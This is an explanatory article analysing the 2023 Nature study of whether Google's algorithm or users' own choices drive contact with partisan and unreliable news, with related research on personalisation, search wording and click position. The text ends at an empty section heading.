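# The 2023 Nature study of partisan news on Google Search by Robertson, Lazer and colleagues

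## What did the study ask, and how did it measure the answer?

In May 2023, six researchers from Stanford, Northeastern and Rutgers universities published a study of Google Search in Nature, *Users choose to engage with more partisan news...* (Robertson, Green and colleagues, 2023). They wanted to know whether Americans come into contact with partisan and unreliable news sites through Google's algorithmic curation, meaning how its software selects and ranks content, or through their own choices. During the 2018 and 2020 US elections, they recorded the links that volunteers saw on Google, the links those volunteers clicked, and everything else they visited on the web. They concluded that choice mattered more, because the news people chose fitted their politics better, and came from unreliable sites more often, than the news Google showed them.

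Ronald Robertson led the study, which he conceived with Christo Wilson, a computer scientist, and David Lazer, a political scientist, both at Northeastern. Jon Green designed the regression analysis, and Katherine Ognyanova of Rutgers helped design the surveys. The five of them wrote the paper with Damian Ruck. *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, a 2022 preprint of the paper by Robertson, Green and colleagues, describes the methods at length.

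### Two explanations for one pattern

The internet activist Eli Pariser popularised the term "filter bubble" in his 2011 book of that name. In an interview on the day the book came out, The Marginalian's *The Filter Bubble* (2011), he described it as "the personal universe of information that you live in online", built for each user by software that guesses what the user will click. A filter bubble forms when algorithmic curation narrows what a person sees. The suspected cause is usually personalisation, which means showing different users different results for the same query because of who they are or what they did before. Pariser's starting point was a Google blog post announcing personalised search for everyone. After reading it, he and a friend tried the same search and found that their results hardly matched.

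An echo chamber is a setting in which most of what a person meets agrees with their views, here mainly through their own choices. This worry is older than the filter bubble. In *Republic.com* (2001), Cass Sunstein, then a law professor at Chicago, argued that people who can filter everything they read will end up with ever louder echoes of their own opinions. His essay *Democracy and the Internet* (2001) explained that people with firm views choose like-minded sites, which seldom link to their opponents. The result is what Nicholas Negroponte of MIT called the "Daily Me", a news package whose reader has picked every part in advance. The echo chamber and the filter bubble have always overlapped somewhat. One of Sunstein's examples was the TiVo television recorder, which let viewers choose their programmes but also learned their tastes and suggested more.

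If a Republican's browser log shows mostly visits to Fox News from Google, Google may have learned her habits and moved Fox to the top of her results, or it may have given her the same ten links as everyone else and she chose Fox. Both explanations predict that partisans will see and select news that suits them, as Robertson and colleagues point out, so click data alone can't distinguish between them. A copy of the results page can help. If Google is doing the sorting, Republicans' and Democrats' pages should differ before anyone clicks, whereas if the users are doing it, the pages should be similar and the clicks should differ.

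Search results depend on what the user types, a complication that social media feeds do not pose in the same form. Two people can see different results without any personalisation because they typed different words. The researchers therefore also turned the wording of each participant's searches into numerical scores, which they could hold constant when comparing groups.

### What earlier researchers could not see

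Before this study, researchers had mostly used one of two indirect methods to study what Google shows people. Some ran searches with simulated users and recorded the results, but no real person had chosen to make those searches. Others collected real people's browsing logs and used the clicks to infer what Google had shown them, so they never saw the links people hadn't clicked. Researchers inside the platforms could see both what people were shown and what they clicked, as Facebook's did for a 2015 study of its News Feed, but outsiders had no such access.

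The Northeastern group had itself run one of the best-known audits, first published in 2013. Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017), including Lazer and Wilson, give the extended version in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*. They paid 200 Google users two dollars each, through Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace for small online jobs, to let a web page run the same 80 searches in their browsers. Two fresh accounts with almost no history ran each search at the same moment. Fresh accounts should get identical results, so any difference between them is noise, for instance from Google testing a new layout or updating its index. The real users' results differed from a fresh account's 11.7% more often than the fresh accounts' results differed from each other, and the researchers attributed that excess to personalisation.

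Most of the differences in search results came from location. For example, people who searched for a chain of shops got the branches near them. The group then built artificial accounts that varied one trait at a time: age, gender, browser, or a history of searches and clicks typical of some income or education bracket. Only being logged in to Google and the computer's IP address, which indicates its rough location, measurably changed the results. Every account got the same boxes of news links that Google inserts among its results.

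That counts against the filter-bubble theory, but the design had limitations. The real users' searches had to travel over an unencrypted connection, on which Google switched off some kinds of personalisation. The scripts also waited eleven minutes between searches, because one search could affect the results of the next for about ten minutes. Somebody who searched for "hawaii" and then for Urban Outfitters, for example, also got results for the shops in Hawaii. The wait excluded this effect from the measurements, although ordinary users encounter it all the time. Nobody in the experiment was looking for anything, so there were no choices to compare with the results. Hannák and colleagues warned that their method could detect personalisation but could not establish its absence.

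A second audit brought the group closer to the 2023 design. In *Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search*, Robertson, Jiang and colleagues (2018) had 187 people install a browser extension after Donald Trump's inauguration, collected results pages from their computers, and found little evidence of a filter bubble. The preprint still groups that work with the audits that estimated what users might have seen. The group had yet to record people's own searches and what they did next. In *New research pushes back against charge that Google search engine creates partisan 'filter bubble'* (Stening, 2023), Wilson described the Nature study to a Northeastern reporter as "the latest iteration of that same finding" with better techniques.

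### Recording searches, clicks and visits

The first wave of volunteers came from a survey that the polling company YouGov ran in October 2018, shortly before the midterm elections. The researchers expected a small sample and recruited extra strong partisans, since earlier work had found that a small, mostly partisan minority accounts for much of the exposure to partisan and unreliable news. The second wave came from the COVID States Project, a much larger survey that recruited respondents through the firm PureSpectrum and set quotas for race, gender and age in each state. In both waves, people placed themselves on a seven-point scale from strong Democrat to strong Republican. The researchers then told them what a Chrome or Firefox extension would collect and offered to pay them to install it.

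Three measurements came out of this.

*Exposure* means the links that appeared on a participant's first page of Google results, including links the participant may not have scrolled down to see. Each time a participant searched, the extension saved a copy of that page's code, and a separate program extracted the links.

A *follow* is a visit to a link made directly from a Google results page. In 2018 the researchers took follows from Google History, the log of clicks that Google keeps for each account holder. They asked participants to stay logged in so that the extension could fetch the log. Because earlier research had found that logging in was one of the few triggers of personalisation, this request gave Google, if anything, more opportunity to tailor results. By 2020 Google had changed the system, and the team wrote a replacement, Tab Activity, which recorded which browser tab was active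 at each moment. In the preprint, a visit generally counts as a follow if it happens within one minute of the participant seeing the results.

*Overall engagement* means all the web addresses a participant visited, including those they typed in, reached through links on social media, or clicked on Google. The researchers measured it using Browser History, the record that Chrome and Firefox already keep.

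The researchers dropped data from anyone whose first and last recorded actions lay less than ten days apart, on the assumption that such people had installed the extension and quickly thought better of it. The preprint's supplement lists what was left:

| Wave | Measure | Source | People | Days covered | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Exposure | Saved results pages | 275 | 73 | 102,114 searches |
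| 2018 | Follows | Google History | 262 | 253 | 279,680 links |
| 2018 | Overall engagement | Browser History | 333 | 253 | 14,677,297 addresses |
| 2020 | Exposure | Saved results pages | 459 | 205 | 226,035 searches |
| 2020 | Follows | Tab Activity | 459 | 207 | 212,796 links |
| 2020 | Overall engagement | Browser History | 688 | 299 | 31,202,830 addresses |

The days run from the first to the last record across all participants, so it's possible that no one took part for the whole span. The two Browser History groups total 1,021 people, the same number of participants that Rutgers' release *Are Search Engines Bursting the Filter Bubble?* gives. Other counts agree less well. The preprint's main text gives slightly more searches (105,327 and 227,659) than its table, and for 2020 Stening reports 418 people where the table has 459. Stening and the table both give 226,035 searches, so the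 authors can't simply have removed 41 searchers between the two versions. It seems likelier that they counted people differently.

### Putting a number on a page of links

To identify which links were news, the researchers merged four existing lists into a single list of 11,902 websites. They labelled a site unreliable if NewsGuard, a company whose journalists rate news sites, scored it below 60 out of 100, or if an earlier study of fake news on Twitter had marked it as unreliable. The two sources together gave 2,962 unreliable sites.

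The study measured a site's partisanship with the partisan audience score from the 2018 audit. Robertson, Jiang and colleagues had calculated the score from a large panel of Twitter users whom they had matched to voter registration records. A site scores -1 if only registered Democrats shared it, 1 if only registered Republicans did, and 0 if equal proportions of both did. Proportions matter because the panel's sharing leaned heavily Democratic. Democrats shared the Wall Street Journal 43,926 times and Republicans 20,504 times, yet it scores 0.011, close to the middle. The preprint's counts imply that one Democratic share weighs a little less than half as much as one Republican share.

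The score reflects who shares links to a site and does not directly measure what the site publishes, so a score of zero does not mean the site is neutral. A Democrat who links to a Fox article to denounce it moves Fox's score to the left just as a Democrat who admires the article would. Every article on a site also gets the same score. Only 2,584 of the 11,902 news sites on the list have a score, though that is more than other scales covered.

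A results page usually holds several news links, and people click the top ones far more than the rest. So the researchers used a rank-weighted average, a version of a measure set out in *Quantifying Search Bias* (2017), a study of political searches on Twitter. It takes two steps. For each position *r* on the page, average the scores of all links from the top down to *r*:

B(r) = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sᵣ) / r

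Then average those running averages over all *n* positions:

Bʷ = (B(1) + B(2) + … + B(n)) / n

The top link enters every one of the running averages, while the bottom link enters only the last.

Suppose a page's news links are, in order, the New York Times (-0.260), Fox News (0.608) and CNN (-0.118). The running averages are -0.260 after one link, 0.174 after two and 0.077 after three. The page's score is the mean of these, about -0.003, which is almost exactly the centre of the scale. If Fox and the Times swapped places, the running averages would be 0.608, 0.174 and 0.077, and the page would score about 0.286. A plain average would be 0.077 in either order. With three links, the first gets 61% of the weight and the last 11%; with ten, the shares are 29% and 1%.

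The researchers averaged these page scores to get each participant's exposure. For follows and overall engagement, they took the ordinary mean over all of a participant's news visits, without weighting by rank. This is reasonable, since a click already shows where the person's attention went. Of the three measures, only exposure depends on an assumption about how attention falls off down the page.

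### Who took part, and what the extension missed

Only 11.5% of the 3,106 survey respondents in 2018, and 0.4% of the 189,711 in 2020, installed the extension and supplied at least some data. Quotas can make survey respondents resemble the country, but they don't control who then agrees to share their browsing history with a university. About half of the 2018 installers and 45% of those in 2020 had a four-year degree, compared with 31% of American adults. Strong Republicans made up 27.5% of the 2018 installers, by design, but only 12.6% of those in 2020, below their national share of about 17%. If the 12.6% share held among the 459 people with usable results pages, the 2020 exposure figures for strong Republicans rest on fewer than 60 people.

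Nobody knows whether the people who installed the study's browser extension searched and clicked like everybody else. This matters less for the comparison between what participants saw and what they clicked than for any estimate for the whole country, because each participant supplies both sides of the comparison. Even so, the study would have missed a filter bubble that formed only around people who would never install such an extension.

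The extension worked only on desktop and laptop computers, although Americans increasingly get their news on phones. It saved only the first page of results, but most people never look at the second. It did not save Google searches made in private browser windows, which volunteers who knew about the recording might well have used for embarrassing searches. It also did not save results from other search engines. According to the Browser History data, Google handled 74% of the participants' searches in 2018 and 69% in 2020, and Bing handled most of the rest.

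Timing is a bigger problem for the first wave. The extension could save results pages only after a person installed it, but Google History and Browser History included activity from before the study began. The 2018 follows therefore span 253 days, while the exposure data span only 73. There are more than two and a half times as many follows as recorded searches, so many of those clicks, probably most, came from results pages that were never recorded. A gap between what people saw and what they followed in 2018 could partly reflect differences in the news between the two periods. In 2020 the periods are almost the same length, 205 and 207 days, and both records began only with installation. This makes the second wave the better test of which links people followed from the results they saw.

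## What did participants see, click and read?

Google showed strong Republicans and strong Democrats much the same mix of news sites. The two groups clicked on somewhat different ones, and they differed most in their browsing as a whole. Robertson and colleagues summarise this with the partisan gap, the average score for strong Republicans minus the average score for strong Democrats. The third version of their preprint gives the gap at each stage, along with pairs of outlets that lie about as far apart on the scale:

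| Stage | Gap in 2018 | Similar distance | Gap in 2020 | Similar distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.062 | MSNBC to Mother Jones | 0.037 | Washington Post to New York Times |
| Follows | 0.106 | Newsmax to InfoWars | 0.096 | Newsmax to InfoWars |
| Overall engagement | 0.206 | Salon to Jacobin | 0.134 | Fox News to Breitbart |

The two outlets in each of these pairs are close together on the same side of the scale. The New York Times and Fox News, by comparison, are 0.868 apart. The widest gap in the table is less than a quarter of that distance, and the 2020 exposure gap is about 4% of it. The typical strong Republican and the typical strong Democrat did not have very different news diets, even across all their browsing, though these averages can hide individuals with very one-sided habits.

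The gaps at the different stages rank in the same order in both waves, and the gap in overall engagement was more than three times the gap in exposure in each. In 2020, when the records of results and clicks covered the same months, the gap in follows was 2.6 times the gap in exposure.

Some of that widening could arise because people's clicks and browsing vary more than their search results do. But party also accounts for a larger share of the variation at each step. In 2018, party identification alone explained 8.5% of the differences between people in exposure, 10.6% in follows and 22.9% in overall engagement. In 2020 the figures were 4%, 6% and 13%.

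### Party, age and the wording of searches

The differences in exposure between the seven party groups were small, but in both waves they were larger than random variation would easily produce. To find out where the differences came from, the researchers ran regressions that compared each group with independents. They began with party and age, then added race, gender, education and interest in news. For exposure and follows, they also added search wording, scored on nine scales built from words that tend to occur together.

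With everything included, strong partisans' news differed from independents' by these amounts (positive numbers mean further right):

| Stage | Strong Democrats, 2018 | Strong Democrats, 2020 | Strong Republicans, 2018 | Strong Republicans, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| Follows | -0.006 | 0.003 | 0.085 | 0.063 |
| Overall engagement | -0.097 | -0.031 | 0.099 | 0.080 |

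None of the four exposure figures is statistically distinguishable from zero. Without controls, strong Republicans in 2020 saw news 0.040 to the right of what independents saw, but most of that gap disappeared once the researchers controlled for age, other demographics and search wording. Adding the scales for search wording raised the explained share of the variation in exposure from 15% to 34% in 2018, and from 8% to 19% in 2020.

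Two differences in exposure remained after the controls. Republican leaners (people who call themselves independent but lean towards the party) saw news 0.093 further right than independents in 2018, and "not very strong" Republicans saw news 0.036 further right in 2020. Strong Republicans did not show the clearest effect, and different groups stood out in each wave. Both findings count against the idea that Google was sorting people by party. Republican leaners also made up only 4.2% of the people who installed the extension in 2018, or about 15 people, so a few unusual searchers could have produced the 2018 result.

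Strong Republicans clicked on news in their search results that scored about 0.09 to the right of what independents clicked on in 2018, and 0.06 to the right in 2020. Strong Democrats clicked on much the same sites as independents. The preprint doesn't explain this asymmetry. It may arise because Google mostly returns mainstream national outlets, which tend to score slightly left of zero, so Democrats can find congenial sources without passing over the usual results. The evidence for the 2020 Republican difference is also weaker than the preprint's text suggests. The difference is statistically significant only at the 10% level, not the usual 5%, and it isn't significant even at 10% when the model includes demographics but leaves out search wording.

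Strong Democrats' overall engagement was further left than that of independents, and strong Republicans' was further right. The Democratic difference was much smaller in 2020, and with all the controls it is also significant only at the 10% level. That year, Democratic leaners differed from independents by -0.054, more than strong Democrats did. Political scientists have found before that leaners often behave in a more partisan way than people who identify weakly with a party.

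Age had a clearer relationship with exposure than party did. With search wording and the other controls included, people aged 65 and over saw news that scored 0.115 further right than the news seen by people aged 18 to 24 in 2018, and 0.036 further right in 2020. Older people also clicked on and visited more right-leaning news. These differences could arise without Google using anyone's age, as Hannák and colleagues had found that changing the age on a test account did not change its results. Older people may live in different places, or their searches may differ in ways that the nine wording scales cannot capture. The 2018 comparison group also had about two dozen people at most, because only 6.7% of that year's installers were under 25.

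### How much of the news was unreliable?

Unreliable news was rare at every stage, but how rare depends on what one divides by. These are the preprint's averages across participants, with the last row for each year giving the percentage of participants who accounted for 90% of all contact with unreliable news:

| Year | Percentage | Exposure | Follows | Overall engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Unreliable, of news links | 2.05% | 2.36% | 3.03% |
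| 2018 | Unreliable, of all links | 0.12% | 0.23% | 0.23% |
| 2018 | News, of all links | 14.31% | 8.10% | 7.11% |
| 2018 | Participants behind 90% | 31.3% | 28.2% | 12.0% |
| 2020 | Unreliable, of news links | 0.72% | 2.03% | 1.86% |
| 2020 | Unreliable, of all links | 0.04% | 0.06% | 0.04% |
| 2020 | News, of all links | 14.71% | 3.47% | 3.24% |
| 2020 | Participants behind 90% | 25.1% | 7.2% | 11.9% |

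Robertson and colleagues base their comparison on the share of news links. In the main text, they describe the exposure figures, 2.05% and 0.72%, as the percentage of results pages with at least one unreliable site, but the supplementary table shows that they are percentages of news links. The percentages of results pages with at least one such site were 2.46% and 1.18%.

In 2020, unreliable sites made up more than twice as large a share of the news links in participants' browsing as in their search results. But unreliable news made up the same share of all links in both, 0.04%, because news fills far more of a results page than of people's browsing, most of which has nothing to do with news. The share of news links is the better measure of how good a person's news is, while the share of all links is better for measuring how often a person runs into an unreliable site. As a share of all links,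 unreliable news was more common in browsing than in search results only in the 2018 data.

The choice of weighting matters just as much. The averages in the table count every participant equally, so a person who opened ten news links, two of them unreliable, affects the result as much as a person who opened ten thousand. The preprint's raw counts make it possible to count every link equally instead. By that measure, unreliable sites made up 0.88% of the news links on results pages in 2020 and 0.71% of all news visits, which reverses the order found in the averages. The 2018 order stays the same, with 1.8% of news links on results pages and 2.9% of all news visits. As a share of all links, including those to non-news sites, unreliable news was more common in search results than in browsing in both waves.

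Averaging over people is a reasonable way to describe the typical user. But the claim that people's browsing contained more unreliable news than Google showed them is much less certain than the same claim about partisan news, at least for 2020.

The 2020 follows can't settle the matter because they include only 195 unreliable links, fewer than one for every two participants. The concentration figure for that stage, 7.2%, corresponds to about 33 people, but with so few links, the total was bound to look concentrated. The figures for overall engagement are stronger evidence because they rest on thousands of visits. In both waves, about 12% of participants accounted for 90% of visits to unreliable news, whereas exposure was spread over a quarter or more of them. Bing seems to resemble Google. *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* (2024) reports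 that Bing also showed its users few unreliable sources, and that most of the engagement came from people searching for those particular sites.

In regressions with demographic controls, strong Republicans visited about three and a half times as much unreliable news as independents in 2018 and about three times as much in 2020. Strong Democrats showed no such difference. Participants aged 45 and over visited nearly three times as much unreliable news as the youngest group in 2020, but the age difference in 2018 disappeared with the controls. The regressions with full controls did not show that Google had exposed strong Republicans to more unreliable news than independents in either year.

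The follows are much harder to interpret. In 2018, strong Democrats clicked on far more unreliable links than independents did, but the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for demographics. In 2020, strong Republicans clicked on more of them, though again the difference was significant only at the 10% level. There were only 661 unreliable follows in 2018 and 195 in 2020, so a few people can change the result.

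Strong Democrats whose browsing leaned further left visited proportionally more unreliable news in both waves, as did strong Republicans whose browsing leaned further right in 2018. These patterns cancelled out across the whole sample, leaving almost no correlation between partisan lean and unreliable news. The researchers found no similar pattern in either group's search results or follows.

### The trouble with scoring whole websites

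The study gives each website a single partisan score. A Republican's click on a Wall Street Journal editorial attacking Democrats therefore counts the same as a Democrat's click on a Journal report about a Republican scandal. Robertson and colleagues acknowledge that they can't detect differences within a site. The reliability labels also apply to whole sites, so a false story in the New York Times would count as reliable news.

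Jon Green and David Lazer, who both worked on the 2023 study, later helped measure how much this matters on social media. *Curation Bubbles* (Green, McCabe and colleagues, 2025) compared the audiences of individual stories with the audiences of the sites that published them. It defines a curation bubble as a set of users who share and read politically consistent stories from many different sources. These users might share links from the Journal, the Times and CNN, and look open-minded to anyone who counts only the websites, but choose only stories that help their own side.

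Their Twitter data came from a panel of up to 1.6 million accounts matched to American voter records. They analysed 369,675 political stories that panel members had shared from 718 websites in 2017 and 2018. A commercial model had estimated how likely each user was to be a Democrat. The researchers converted those estimates to a scale from -1 to 1 and averaged them over everyone who shared a story. They also analysed 214,995 political stories on Facebook from 780 websites. The Facebook data included views and clicks as well as shares.

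They then tested whether each story's audience differed from its site's usual audience by more than chance, and by at least 0.1 on the scale. The New York Times scored -0.59 on Twitter. An editorial denouncing the shooting of the Republican congressman Steve Scalise scored 0.25, far outside the range expected for a typical Times story with as many shares. Such cases were unusual for the Times, where only 5% of stories differed from the site's average by enough to pass the test. (These scores are not interchangeable with those in the search study, because they do not correct for the Democratic lean of Twitter's users. The Wall Street Journal scores -0.34 here, close to the average for all the links in the Twitter data.)

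Average scores described the stories of moderate sites least well. A site gets an extreme score only if the same side consistently shares its stories, but a moderate score can mean either that both parties share all of its stories about equally or that Democrats share half of them and Republicans the other half. The Journal is closer to the second case, since the stories that Republicans shared most disproportionately were largely conservative opinion pieces, while those at the Democratic end were news reports. Mediaite, which posts clips of politicians and pundits from both parties, and the New York Post were among the sites whose averages were least representative.

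Among people unlikely to be Democrats, the share whose political links averaged to the right of zero was also higher with story scores (39.1%) than with website scores (28%). To check that the story scores reflected content, Green and colleagues had people rate how much 1,000 stories would appeal to each party. The ratings correlated at 0.75 with the story scores and at 0.55 with the website scores. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of the story scores, because the researchers deliberately picked more stories on which the two scores differed.

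Other researchers have since found the same problem by different means. In *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on expert ratings to judge the slant of about a million American articles from 2019. About 70% of the variation in slant was between articles from the same outlet, and the difference between what Republicans and Democrats read on Facebook was 53% larger when measured by article than by outlet. In *A political cartography of news sharing*, Gaisbauer, Pournaki and Ohme (2025) found the problem on German Twitter too, where some outlets supplied different stories to different political audiences.

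In the search study, the gap in overall engagement is the most likely to grow, because it includes visits that began on social media. That would strengthen the study's conclusion. The follows gap could also grow if partisans choose different stories from the same mainstream outlets. But so could the exposure gap, which matters more because the case against a filter bubble depends on that gap being small. Google's results rely heavily on mainstream outlets, and some of these have the moderate scores that are hardest to interpret, so two people could see equal numbers of Journal links but see articles with quite different politics.

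*Curation Bubbles* cannot establish the size of that error, because its evidence comes from Twitter and Facebook, where other users pick out individual stories and pass them on. That does not happen on a results page. Green and colleagues themselves suggest that website and story scores may agree better outside social media. Braghieri and colleagues found some support for this in browsing records. Within each outlet, Republicans and Democrats read articles of nearly the same slant when they went straight to the homepage, but the slant still differed when they arrived through social media. Search could resemble either. The Twitter story scores cover 2017 and 2018, which overlaps with the first wave of saved results pages, so the researchers could use them to rescore at least the widely shared articles that Google showed.

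## Do the results show that users' choices outweigh Google's algorithm?

The partisan gap was smallest on the results pages, where any sorting by Google would have appeared, and it grew as users gained more control over what they saw. This supports the view that users' choices outweigh Google's algorithm. The same pattern appeared in two elections, with different volunteers and partly different recording tools.

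The argument is strong because the gap in exposure on the results pages reflects everything that happens before the click, including any personalisation by account or history, any effect of where people live, and any difference in what they typed. In 2020, these influences together put strong Republicans and strong Democrats only 0.037 apart on a scale two points long. Personalisation alone could have produced a larger gap only if another influence had partly offset it.

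Robertson and colleagues changed how they described this result, although the numbers stayed the same. In the first version of the preprint, from December 2021, they called the two gaps in exposure "a weak filter bubble effect". In the third version, from September 2022, they referred instead to "an absence of filter bubbles in this context". They also added an explanation missing from the first version's discussion, that people's choice of search terms largely explains the small differences in exposure. The abstract published in Nature is a little more careful, describing contact with partisan or unreliable news on Google Search as "driven not primarily by algorithmic curation but by users' own choices".

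"Not primarily" allows for some influence from the algorithm, but it still compares the size of two causes, and the researchers varied neither. They observed three gaps, treated the first as an upper limit on Google's influence, and attributed the widening to users. Other researchers' work is relevant to both steps.

### What changed the results of artificial users

The volunteers typed different searches, so their results pages can't show directly what Google does when a Democrat and a Republican type the same one. In *Personalization of Web Search During the 2020 US Elections* (2022), economists from the University of St. Gallen and the London School of Economics tested this with 150 artificial users, run from October 2020 to February 2021. They placed two Democratic, two Republican and two non-partisan users in each of 25 American cities. Each day, every partisan user visited three to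 five of its ten favourite partisan websites and ran several searches for phrases typical of its side's politicians. None of the 150 had a Google account, but websites could recognise each one by its cookies and browser settings. Every day, all of them also entered the same election-related searches, such as "illegal ballots", which the economists took from Google's lists of trending terms.

Results differed quite a lot between users, with an average pair sharing about six out of eight. The more often users had visited their favourite sites, the more of those sites appeared on their first page, and the sites tended to rank slightly higher. Yet Republican and Democratic users' results did not differ in political lean. The favourites that gained from earlier visits were mostly popular, fairly centrist sites, while fringe sites almost never reached the first page, even for users who visited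 them every day.

Location did affect the politics of the results. Users in Democratic cities saw results further to the left than users in Republican cities, whatever their own party, mainly because Google showed them local news sites.

This is more personalisation than Hannák and colleagues found in earlier tests, where browsing history made no measurable difference. The economists suggest that the large amount of election coverage may be one reason. The experiment found that Google favoured familiar sites, but found no sign that it personalised results by party. Its main weakness is that the artificial users always clicked the first ordinary result. A real Republican who skips CNN every morning to click on Fox gives Google much more to learn from. The 2018 volunteers, whom the researchers had asked to stay logged in, partly make up for this weakness, and their results pages also differed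 only slightly.

The effect of location is harder to attribute to either users' choices or Google's algorithm. A Republican in a Republican city may see a more conservative local paper because Google favours local sites, even without typing or clicking anything conservative. Robertson and colleagues did not control for location in their regressions. However, if Republicans tend to live near other Republicans, the gap in exposure already includes this effect, so it can't have been very large among the study's volunteers.

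### Who is responsible for what a search returns?

Robertson and colleagues count the wording of a search as the user's contribution, but Google decides how narrowly to answer it. A search for the health benefits of caffeine could return pages about benefits only, or pages that weigh benefits against risks. When the researchers held search wording constant in their regressions, they removed every difference that came from the wording, including any that came from how Google responds to it.

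Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, examined this response in 21 studies with 9,906 participants. They first asked 768 people for their beliefs on six topics and for a search they would use to learn more. An assistant who didn't know the hypotheses rated which way each search leaned. In separate experiments, the researchers randomly gave people one of two opposite searches, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad", and asked for their beliefs after they had run it on Google:

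| Topic | Correlation between belief and own search | Searches that leaned either way | Difference in belief after opposite searches (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caffeine and health | 0.13 | 25% | 1.08 |
| Future gas prices | 0.23 | 16% | 0.54 |
| Future crime rates | 0.13 | 9% | 0.29 |
| Nuclear energy | 0.19 | 17% | 1.39 |
| Coronavirus and the economy | 0.24 | 34% | 0.50 |
| Bitcoin and society | 0.21 | 13% | 0.69 |

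One-sided searches had large effects, but most people didn't write them, and the link between belief and wording was weak. The link was stronger (0.34) when people picked a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of those people said they had worded their search to confirm what they believed. The rest hardly chose the slant in their wording the way people choose to click on a favourite newspaper.

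The results pages, not the search terms alone, caused the differences in belief. When Leung and Urminsky told people they were seeing results for different caffeine searches but showed everyone the same page, their beliefs did not differ. Reading ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) answers to opposite one-sided questions also moved people's beliefs apart, by roughly half a standard deviation on gas prices, crime and nuclear energy, even though the answers acknowledged the other side.

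The researchers then compared ways of reducing the effect. Having people run a second search did not weaken the link between their beliefs before and after. Before searching, another group had to consider how the opposite search might have changed their view. This roughly halved the difference between people who ran opposite caffeine searches, from 1.67 points to 0.87 on a seven-point scale.

Changing the search results shifted users' views without any effort from them. In one study, 770 people wrote their own searches about age and thinking ability on a custom search engine. Those who got a balanced set of results were 0.6 points more positive about ageing minds afterwards than those who got the results for their own words. The two groups found their results about equally useful and relevant. A chatbot instructed to give balanced answers had a similar effect.

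The same words can therefore lead to different beliefs depending on how a search engine handles them, so attributing the whole effect of wording to the user is partly an arbitrary choice. These experiments are less helpful on whether broader results would bring opponents closer together, because most of them measured only a shift in the average belief. One caffeine study provides more direct evidence. Each extra point of prior belief was associated with 0.64 extra points of belief afterwards among people who used their own search terms, and 0.55 among those who had to use a broad term, which is only a modest improvement. Leung and Urminsky also kept party politics out of their study on age, which they ran amid criticism of President Biden's age, and they acknowledge that the effects may be smaller on polarised topics.

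Ekström, Madison and colleagues (2023), in *The search query filter bubble*, asked 54 people in Sweden to choose one of six searches on each of eight political subjects. On immigration, the options included "immigration open society" and "immigration repatriation". People tended to pick searches that matched their own political leaning on every subject except Islam, and their politics, age and sex together explained between 12% and 39% of the variation in their choices. A separate group of 15 people sorted printouts of the Google results from left-wing to right-wing. The political lean of a search correlated at 0.60 with the lean of its results.

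Ekström and colleagues call this a "self-imposed filter bubble", though they add that search engines also influence the wording by suggesting searches. Their participants had to choose from a list of search phrases, and at least two said they might not have used any of them. The researchers took the phrases from news coverage because the popular searches they found on Google Trends were mostly neutral. This supports the Nature study, because if most real political searches are neutral, differences in wording should produce only a small gap in exposure, as they did among the American volunteers.

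The best evidence against the study's conclusion comes from people who wrote their own searches about abortion. Habib, Stoldt and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Amplification of biases on Google Search*, surveyed 227 students at an American university in June 2022, around the time the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade. The students imagined seeing social media posts, such as one about a doctor who lost a licence for performing an abortion, and searched on their own computers to learn more. Supporters and opponents of abortion rights got different websites, titles and summaries. The two groups' results differed at least 16% more than those of randomly formed groups, but they did not differ on a question about washing chicken.

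The two groups' searches meant much the same thing but used different words. In a statistical model, the students' attitudes were linked to their results through this difference in wording, with no significant direct effect. The researchers then ran the same searches on profiles with no history. Wording mattered about as much as before, but the model explained less of the variation in results (an R² of 0.3 instead of 0.5). The tendency of abortion opponents' searches to return right-leaning sources also weakened, and their tendency to return less credible sources disappeared.

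Habib and colleagues conclude that personalisation adds to the divergence. They may be right, but their comparison doesn't isolate its effect, because repeating the searches in a laboratory changes the computer, the timing and perhaps the location as well as the search history. If Google had been using the students' attitudes in a way not reflected in the words they searched, the first model should also have shown a direct effect. Almost all the students were aged 18 to 20, and the study covered only one topic.

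The Nature study averaged the news results from all of a person's searches over weeks or months, so large differences on a few contested subjects could easily disappear. The small gap in exposure it found is good evidence about people's search results as a whole, but much weaker evidence about what they see when they look up a contested subject such as abortion.

### Clicks depend on position

A follow also partly reflects the search engine's ranking, because people click on what is near the top. Ulloa and Kacperski (2022), in *Search engine effects on news consumption*, recorded the browsing of 280 Germans over about two months in 2021. They tested whether people clicked on a news result because it ranked highly or because they already knew the source, as measured by their earlier visits to it. A higher position strongly predicted a click, with an odds ratio of 2.95 (a ratio of 1 would mean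 no relationship), while familiarity with the source didn't predict clicks.

Some of this relationship may reflect relevance, since Google tries to put the best answer first. People were also more selective about news, clicking on the top result 32% of the time when it was news and 47% of the time when it was not.

Ulloa and Kacperski left out every search that named a news source, because a person who types the name of a newspaper has already chosen it. Their finding on familiarity is therefore weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that partisans search for news and pick out their favourite outlets. The American data include such searches, so when someone types "fox news" and Google puts Fox at the top, the link counts as exposure even though the user asked for it. The gap in exposure therefore partly reflects users' choices and probably overstates Google's part.

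Position also can't easily explain why the gap between the parties is wider in follows than in exposure. If Google ranked Fox higher for Republicans, the rank-weighted exposure score would reflect that. If Google ranked the links in the same order for everyone and people clicked the top one, the two parties' clicks would be as similar as their results. The wider gap in follows therefore suggests that people sometimes passed over higher-ranked links for ones they preferred. This inference depends on the weights in the exposure score roughly matching how people click, which the researchers assumed.

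The German data fit the Nature study in another way. Apart from their visits through Google, participants made 88% of their news visits to three favourite sites. The three news sites that Google showed them most often supplied 56% of their news results. Clicking on news results added about three new sites to the average of nine they visited otherwise. Google widened the range of sources for these participants, but the sample includes only people who clicked on at least one news result.

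### Visits that began on other platforms

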